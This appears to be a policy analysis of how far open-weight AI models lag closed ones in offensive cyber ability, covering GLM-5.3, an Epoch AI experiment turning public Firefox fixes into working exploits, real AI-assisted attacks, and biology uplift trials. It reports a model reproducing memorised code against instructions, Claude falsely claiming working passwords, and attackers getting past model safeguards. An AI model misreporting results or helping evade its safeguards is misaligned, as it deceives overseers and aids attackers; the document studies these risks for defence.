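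Other groups get similar answers by different methods. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of a closed model from February. Lyptus Research measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can do, and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that gives each model a single cyber score. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the index, a score the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

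| Source | Open-weight models tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

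The last two rows differ by only two or three months, but the best closed models improved a lot in that time. GLM-5.3 came out in August. Mythos Preview had just appeared four months earlier, while the best closed models six or seven months earlier were at about the level of Opus 4.6. So if both estimates count from the release date, they disagree about whether an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview overall. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 was better at some cyber skills than others, and the two groups weighted those skills differently.

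The lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that the public ones understate the general gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly.

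It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every d months and open-weight models are L months behind. The best closed model can then complete tasks longer than the best open-weight model can by a factor of

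2^(L ÷ d)

Lyptus Research found that the length of cyber tasks models could do had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, so closed models could do tasks about twice as long. If the length doubled every three months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could do tasks 3.7 times as long. Defenders with the best models would have no more time than before, but they would have a bigger advantage over attackers who had to wait for open models to catch up.

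In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model known to have completed Zero Energy. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, a comparable one would arrive between January and April 2027. The NCSC thinks open models will probably reach that level during 2027. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in April. Evidence that partly answered this question came within weeks.

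### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview in a similar way, but for much longer.

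The improvement had been quick. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, says that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months before, and that all the gains came from further training. Z.ai calls the new cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected, but Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks. Either way, a developer with a good enough base model may be able to close much of a gap without paying to train a larger one. Kimi K3 had achieved no complete attacks in July on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

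On September 29, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview can. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be luck. On this skill, an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months.

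The totals don't show whether the two models can exploit the same flaws. A model that always succeeds on five of the 41 flaws could get the same score as one that sometimes succeeds on twenty, but the second could be used against more victims. The leading developers also had newer models by then. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial attacks, GLM-5.3 earned 54.4% of the available points and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 earned 78.0%, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

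The gap is wider on longer attacks. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. AsiaOne also reports that in other tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Its scores on any test built from published flaws therefore call for some caution, although Irregular did not find that it had done so on ExploitBench.

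Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with cheap open-weight ones. It has also spent months defending its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests but never past those of its own protected models, a result that helps it sell Claude. Irregular's results also suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, since the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Anthropic's capability result is less obviously self-serving, because it implies that a model customers can download is nearly as good at this work as one Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks.

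The release may have mattered more to attackers than a four-month lag suggests. Those who could not get past the safeguards on closed models had been limited to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, they gained several months of frontier progress in a day. This kind of jump is expected under both views.

### Epoch AI's test of the patch gap

GLM-5.3 also made it possible to test what an attacker with little money could do with a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix's code and the release of the update that contains it. Browser makers often leave such a gap, but exploiting it used to take considerable time and expertise, or access to a restricted model.

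Researchers at Epoch AI imitated an unsophisticated attacker. For each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information public on the day of release and up to 48 hours to produce a working attack. It succeeded against all six. Visiting a web page would have been enough to expose files on a user's computer, including saved passwords. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened, though the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

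The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. That is about a hundred times the $1,000 figure for Firefox, but that figure leaves out the cost of building a realistic test environment and experimenting. With those included, the Firefox project also cost more than $100,000, or more than $16,000 for each of its six successes. The $1,000 figure applies to a group that already has a working system and wants to reuse it. It is much too low for a beginner's first attack, unless someone else has shared the system.

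The model succeeded against Firefox but failed against Chrome. Ament and colleagues don't think this is strong evidence that Chrome was safe, since better instructions or the next open-weight model might have succeeded. They expected the weights of one candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released within days. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied partly on a flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release, so similar attacks should now be harder.

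The experiment bears on the dispute between the two views mainly because it shows how strong models can help weaker ones. A restricted model such as Mythos Preview finds a flaw, which is the hardest step, and a defender publishes a fix. The fix then helps attackers whose weaker models could perhaps never have found the flaw themselves. Repairing the flaw still isn't a mistake, since an attacker might have found it anyway, but a large repair effort gives attackers with ordinary models more flaws to exploit for as long as users are slow to install the fixes.

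### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, saw GLM-5.3 as a test of the warnings about Mythos Preview. In early autumn, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he argued that the model had crossed the supposed threshold with little public sign of any change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but expected an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. He added that people who feared open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction, which was on course to be proved wrong.

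His argument has two weaknesses. The first is that one month without a catastrophic attack is weak evidence about rare events. If GLM-5.3 had raised the chance of such an attack to 2% a month, there would still have been a 98% chance of none in the first month, but about a 22% chance of at least one within a year. The month did provide evidence against the most alarming forecasts, those of immediate and obvious damage.

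The second is that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start of more than four months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared in August. An accidental release in April would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. So if there is little harm in the autumn, we can't tell from Lambert's comparison whether the model was never so dangerous or the head start worked.

A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view. He still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He wrote that "fine" was probably the wrong word for a costly period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software. He gave more credit to those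 who had soberly predicted instability. But he still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and so far he had seen only the first.

Some critics replied that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, and Lambert answered with examples. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had made the weaker claim that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been more reasonable in predicting chaos.

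Much of this argument is about words, but there is also a real disagreement. Lambert points out that even Epoch AI's Firefox attack was only one step, since an attacker must still get people to visit the page and then do something harmful with what they gain. If the other steps are hard, a model that removes one step will speed up ordinary attacks without causing many catastrophic ones. October's record number of disclosures doesn't settle the question, because defenders also disclose flaws, usually to fix them. The record could reflect more people attacking, more people repairing, or both, so the attacks themselves are better evidence.

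### What a few months can buy

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. She argues that society can't expect to stop such capabilities from spreading, but gets some warning and should use it to prepare. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the same case more bluntly. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

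People may be able to download a model some time before they can run one as capable on their own computers. GLM-5.3's base model has about 700 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use it have to rent computing power or pay a company that hosts it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Until a comparable model runs on such hardware, a hosting company can at least notice what its customers are doing, although none stopped the Firefox experiment.

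How much a buffer is worth depends on how quickly defenders can use it. They have to find the flaws, check them, write the fixes and get people to install them, and only the last of these directly protects anyone. Suppose the first three take 90 days, and that half of the remaining unprotected users then install the fix every 43 days. If a buffer lasts B days, the share of users still exposed when it ends is

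0.5^((B − 90) ÷ 43)

| Length of the buffer | Users still exposed at the end |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% |
| 4 months | 62% |
| 5 months | 38% |
| 7 months | 14% |

On these invented figures, most users would be exposed at the low end of AISI's estimate, and a small minority at the high end. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would reduce the exposed share after five months from 38% to 30%. Faster repairs have the same effect as a longer lag, and defenders have more control over them. If defenders cut the first 90 days to 60, a four-month lag would be as good as a five-month one.

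In practice, a buffer gives incomplete protection. Some old equipment never receives fixes, so no realistic delay would protect it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. A small hospital or water company outside the access programmes benefits only from repairs that others make. New code also introduces flaws that did not exist when the buffer began.

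For those new flaws, the relevant buffer is the patch gap, which is much shorter. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one release and goes out in the next, an attacker who needs two days to exploit the flaw has about five days to use the attack, plus the time users take to update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to the public release, neither of which depends on keeping any model from attackers.

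The estimates of four to seven months apply only to cyber abilities, and AISI warns against generalizing from them. Even if the lag in biology were the same, defenders could probably do less with that time. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of people in a week, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it.

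## What real cyberattacks have depended on

Tests on software and simulated networks show what someone could do with a given model, while past attacks show which tools attackers chose and how much damage they did. If danger depends on the best model, the worst damage should have come from rare, advanced tools, rather than from common methods used on a large scale, as we would expect if it depends on many weaker models.

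### Four attacks from before the AI boom

| Attack | Main tool | Spread | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (discovered in 2010) | Custom software with four zero-days, probably American and Israeli | About 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges, and very little elsewhere |
| Mirai (2016) | A list of about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords | Up to 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices | Several hours without Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for many users |
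| WannaCry (May 2017) | A leaked American attack tool | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Several billion dollars, by most estimates |
| NotPetya (June 2017) | The same leaked tool, plus software that steals passwords | From Ukrainian businesses to multinational companies | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |

Stuxnet fits the best-system view. It targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. The makers needed several zero-days, detailed knowledge of its equipment and a way to hide the damage from the plant's operators. Ordinary attackers probably could not have managed all that, however many there were. But the harm outside the plant was slight, because the makers had designed the software to act only on equipment that matched their target.

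The Mirai malware fits the view that risk depends on many weaker models. Three young Americans built it to log in to devices whose owners had never changed the password. Hundreds of thousands of hijacked cameras and other devices sending traffic at once can knock a large company offline, though a single camera can do almost nothing. One of the makers then published the code, and other people built their own versions. Within weeks, somebody used Mirai against Dyn, a company whose servers direct browsers to websites, and much of the American web became unreachable for part of a day.

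WannaCry and NotPetya fit both views. By most accounts, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had found a flaw in Windows, built a reliable tool to exploit it and used it quietly for years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations still had not installed it when WannaCry struck 59 days after the fix, or when NotPetya struck 105 days after it. As the best-system view expects, one of the world's most skilled teams had taken the hardest step, but the mass damage came only after others could reuse its work, which fits the many-models view. The theft of a leading model's weights could likewise let others cause mass damage by reusing a top team's work.

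The people who reused the tool were not amateurs, however. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. NotPetya's makers got in through the updates of a popular Ukrainian accounting program and added password theft, so the attack could also reach computers that had the Windows fix. WannaCry was clumsier. A security researcher stopped most of its spread within hours by registering a web address, and the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom. Even so, the tool was strong enough that WannaCry did billions of dollars of damage.

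None of the four attacks met the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, the most costly, would have had to cause at least ten times as much damage to meet it. The four cases are therefore evidence about what causes very large harm, but only indirect evidence about what would cause a catastrophe.

### Zero-days and easier ways in

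Attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, according to Google's yearly count, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Google raises past totals slightly as old cases come to light. It had first counted 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023 (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024*, 2025). Even with these revisions, the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years.

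Skilled groups account for most of the cases that Google could attribute. Charrier and colleagues linked at least ten of the 2025 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups and nine to groups that were probably or certainly motivated by money, up from five the year before. For the first time, they attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies sell their tools to customers, some of whom probably could not have found a zero-day themselves, so the market already spreads advanced capability, as a cheap and capable model would.

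The number of zero-days is a poor guide to the number of victims. In 2025 criminals exploited flaws in Oracle's business software for weeks before a fix existed, then sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations. Much like WannaCry, that campaign needed both an advanced tool and its use against many targets.

Two yearly reviews record how attackers get into systems. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly all from before the newest AI models appeared. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. SecurityWeek adds Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials.

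| How the intrusion began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw, either known or a zero-day | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deceiving someone | 16% phishing, 6% other pretexts | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Using access from an earlier break-in | – | 10% |

The first row combines known flaws with zero-days, so it gives only an upper limit for zero-days. Even if all of those flaws had been zero-days, about two-thirds of intrusions would have begun without one. The true share that began with a zero-day is probably far lower. Britain's NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often relied on flaws that already had a fix (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But the table's figures cover only the first stage of an attack, and an intruder who got in with a stolen password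 may have needed something more advanced later.

This can be true even though Kutscher reports that the mean time between a fix and the first exploitation of the flaw fell to minus seven days, by Mandiant's estimate. That means attackers were on average a week ahead of the fix, but a few very early cases can greatly lower a mean. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. The mean also counts each flaw once, however many victims it has. Spies might use a zero-day against five organisations, and criminals might then use the same flaw against five thousand once the fix has revealed it.

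Criminals also combine their skills without AI. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who deploy ransomware. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, 30% began with an earlier break-in, twice the share in 2024. An attacker who lacks one skill can therefore often get it from someone else, so a model that supplies the same skill adds less risk. A lone attacker without such contacts would gain more from the model.

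All these figures omit undiscovered operations. Skilled attackers are the best at avoiding discovery, so this omission favours the many-models view. Charrier and colleagues found fewer zero-day attacks on browsers in 2025, but think that attackers' better secrecy may partly explain the fall. The median espionage operation Mandiant investigated had lasted 122 days before anyone noticed it. Some lasted nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90 days. An early version of Stuxnet was in circulation by 2007, three years before researchers identified the attack. The public record therefore probably understates how much advanced tools matter, though an attack that brought down a country's power supply would be hard to miss.

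### A few events cause most of the losses

Cyber losses are heavily concentrated in large incidents. In data from the insurer AXA XL, claims of more than $1 million made up 88% of losses, according to Risk & Insurance's *Large Cyber Claims Dominate*. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) found a median cost of $90 million among 50 of the largest incidents that had spread from one organisation to others. NotPetya cost about 110 times that median.

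Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme events are common enough to make up much of the total. A simple formula for the chance that a loss exceeds some large amount x is

Pr(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)ᵃ

where m is the smallest loss in the data and a measures how quickly larger losses become rarer. The lower a is, the heavier the tail.

| Value of a | How common losses above 10x are, compared with losses above x | Total from each tenfold size band, compared with the band below | Effect on the typical worst loss if the number of attacks doubles |
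|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | About a third | 1.6 times as large |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | The same | 2 times as large |
| 0.7 | 1 in 5 | Twice as much | 2.7 times as large |

If a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, so the average of past losses keeps rising as rarer and larger events enter the data. Some estimates for cyber losses fall in this range. Kratz, Debbabi and Dacorogna analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and also found a heavy tail, but concluded that the average loss is finite. Different data sources may explain some of the disagreement, since a global company is unlikely to report its worst losses the way a small French business does.

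The last column of the table seems to support the many-models view, because more attacks make the worst one worse even if no attacker becomes more skilful. This holds only if the extra attacks come from the same mix of small and large attacks as the existing ones. In some older loss data, most of the growth in incidents came from small ones, which suggests that the mix can change as attacks become more frequent.

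We also can't tell from a heavy tail which tools caused the largest losses. In Cyentia's 50 incidents, stolen and misused credentials came up repeatedly, and insiders or outside suppliers contributed to 34, usually as the attackers' way in rather than as the culprits. The largest incident affected 800 other organisations. Ordinary methods can evidently do very large damage if many others depend on the victim.

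Losses also depend on the victim's size. Large companies made 2% of the insurance claims in one set of American data but accounted for 51% of the insured losses, according to Insurance Insider US's *Large companies make up 2% of cyber claims*, so their average claim was about 50 times as large as everyone else's. Some of this inequality would remain even if all attackers had identical tools. An attacker who can try thousands of organisations with little effort is more likely to reach one whose failure would affect many others, even without knowing in advance which one that is.

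### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how the company found and stopped what it called the first reported case of cyber espionage carried out largely by AI. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80–90% of the work against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

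The campaign gives each view some support. A state-backed group chose Claude, one of the best models of the time, and got past its safeguards, which fits the careful form of the best-system view. But the attackers mostly ran ordinary open-source tools, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so people still had to check its results. It mainly allowed the group to attack many organisations at once with few staff. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could also see the activity and ban the accounts.

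Other misuse from the same period was also conventional. Verizon found that the median attacker had used AI for 15 known techniques, and some for 40 or 50. Fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware cases involved a technique with one or no known earlier examples. TechTarget reports that Verizon's researchers worked with Anthropic on the analysis, so the results describe attackers whom an AI company could observe and would miss people who ran open-weight models privately or hid their purpose well.

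Kutscher concludes that the vast majority of breaches in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures, and that AI was not yet directly causing breaches.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, by the security practitioner Sanabria (2026), said that attackers were using AI but that nobody had yet seen an increase in zero-day use. It added that opportunistic attackers could still do well by exploiting flaws that were years old. A week later, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks.

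By November 24, the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September across several sectors, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks earlier, officials launching the agency's annual review had said they saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Both statements can be right, because victims often discover and report attacks late, and the review covers only the year to the end of August.

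The NCSC attributed the rise mainly to "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds for attacking networks, which security testers had built for legitimate work. Attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models, or with closed models accessed through illicit resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But the frameworks made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. They were easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might not be.

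This is the best evidence so far that weaker systems can increase the number of attacks. However, resellers may be offering some of the strongest models, so the attacks may not all have relied on weaker ones. The rise also began at about the time GLM-5.3 became available to download, and attackers had started using a new framework called ARTEX by August. Either could have caused the increase, and they probably reinforced each other.

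ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw a public tool. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting ARTEX on October 8 after reports of abuse. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (Khandelwal, 2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers.

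Two groups linked to China used the tool on a large scale. According to Microsoft, one group's AI agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. The group also took over identities belonging to ConnectWise, a company that supplies software to IT providers, and used them to enter customers' systems. In several cases it gained high-level access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked the other group to a campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted malware at nine of them, or fewer than 5%.

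Both groups could probably have used more specialised tools, but chose one that anybody could download. The many-models view predicts this choice, although the reports don't show which AI models the groups ran inside the framework. The ConnectWise case resembles NotPetya because the attackers in both reached many organisations through one supplier.

On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau did not name the victims or the attackers. The same week, America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure organisations. Khandelwal points out that CISA gave no total and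 did not separate failed attempts from break-ins. CISA agreed with the NCSC that attackers were using the same techniques on the same flaws as before, but faster and against more organisations at once.

Widespread outages hit Microsoft services and several American agencies in the weeks before these warnings. The timing alone is not good evidence of a connection. Officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

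### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published some of the most detailed figures for the autumn. The table uses data from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent personal data leaks through unauthorised access. The data exclude most financial and telecoms companies.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of more than 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
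|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to August | 961 | 6 | 14 | 56 |
| September | 303 | 10 | 5 | 57 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 52 | 22 | 197 |

Businesses had filed only 1,256 such reports in the whole previous financial year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

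The share of large breaches seems to have risen along with the total, when it should have fallen if cheap AI added only minor attacks. Among reports that gave the number of people affected, the share with more than a million was 1.7% from April to September and 3.5% in the first half of October. There were more of these reports in those 16 days than in the previous six months.

But double counting could produce much of this pattern. When a company stores data with a contractor, both may report the same break-in, so an attack on a contractor with 50 clients could appear 51 times. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests this may be common. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", but the official figures can't confirm how many because the regulator sorts breaches by size rather than by method. Even a leak affecting ten million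 people falls far short of a catastrophe as defined here, unless somebody uses the data to cause much greater harm.

### From ordinary attacks to catastrophic ones

No publicly known AI-assisted attack has reached the Preparedness Framework's threshold, but this is only partly reassuring. If none of n independent attacks has been catastrophic, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If there have been 10,000 AI-assisted attacks, for example, the rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a million similar attacks would cause about 300 catastrophes. The real rate is probably much lower, but the absence of a catastrophe so far can't establish that, and it isn't evidence about attacks with models that attackers don't yet have.

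Past attackers also differ from the people who would attempt a catastrophe. Most criminals want money, and bringing down a power grid is a risky way to get it. Sanabria observes that attackers avoid extra work unless forced to do it. Their reliance on old flaws and stolen passwords therefore shows what was enough for the victims they chose, but not what an attack on a well-defended target would need or whether the same people could manage it with a better model. Of the four historical cases, only Stuxnet required the attackers to reach one particular, isolated target, and it needed by far the most advanced tools.

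How much this protects society depends on how well its vital systems are defended. The NCSC blames years of neglected maintenance for many of the weaknesses that AI is now exposing, and thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. If a water company still has an old flaw or an exposed password, attackers may be able to get in without doing anything difficult. Even leading models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, used basic methods in most of those cases, such as reusing exposed credentials, Martin reports.

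## What biology uplift studies have measured

Basic methods are often enough to attack computer networks, but even basic laboratory methods in biology take practice. To test whether AI can make up for a lack of practice, researchers give one group access to AI models and a similar group only the internet, then compare the results.

Those results depend on who the participants are, which models they use, what they have to do and what the comparison group is allowed to use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating all four instead of just calling something an "uplift study". Few studies have tested whether a stronger model helps more than a weaker one, or whether several models help more than one, though both comparisons bear on whether risk depends on the best model or on many weaker ones.

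### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models' safety filters were off. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

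Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them how to do the work. They attempted five standard molecular biology tasks. Three "core" tasks together represent basic skills for making a virus. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three. The success rates in the table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios come from Hong and colleagues.

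| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material (RNA) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
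| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. But two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and the interval in the last row includes both a large drop in the success rate and a rise to more than double.

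Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

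The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). This was one of many comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. But the AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of its members started each task.

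Success also seems to have been concentrated in a few people. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have managed both, but 6.6% and 5.2% did. Only nine people did both, so this is weak evidence that a few novices are much more capable than the rest. If danger comes from large numbers of attackers, these few matter more than the average, and we can't learn much about them from a trial of 153 people.

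Most specialists had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

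### A smaller laboratory trial

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a safe, common procedure that takes about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

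On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI group finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which had no AI. With four successes in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Those who failed could try again, and after two attempts four of the AI group had finished. The paper reports that three of the internet group had finished by then, but its own counts add up to two.

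Observers also helped participants who were stuck, so some people in the internet group may have got further than they would have alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with AI improving practical skill, but that the trial was too small to show it.

### Questions and plans on a computer

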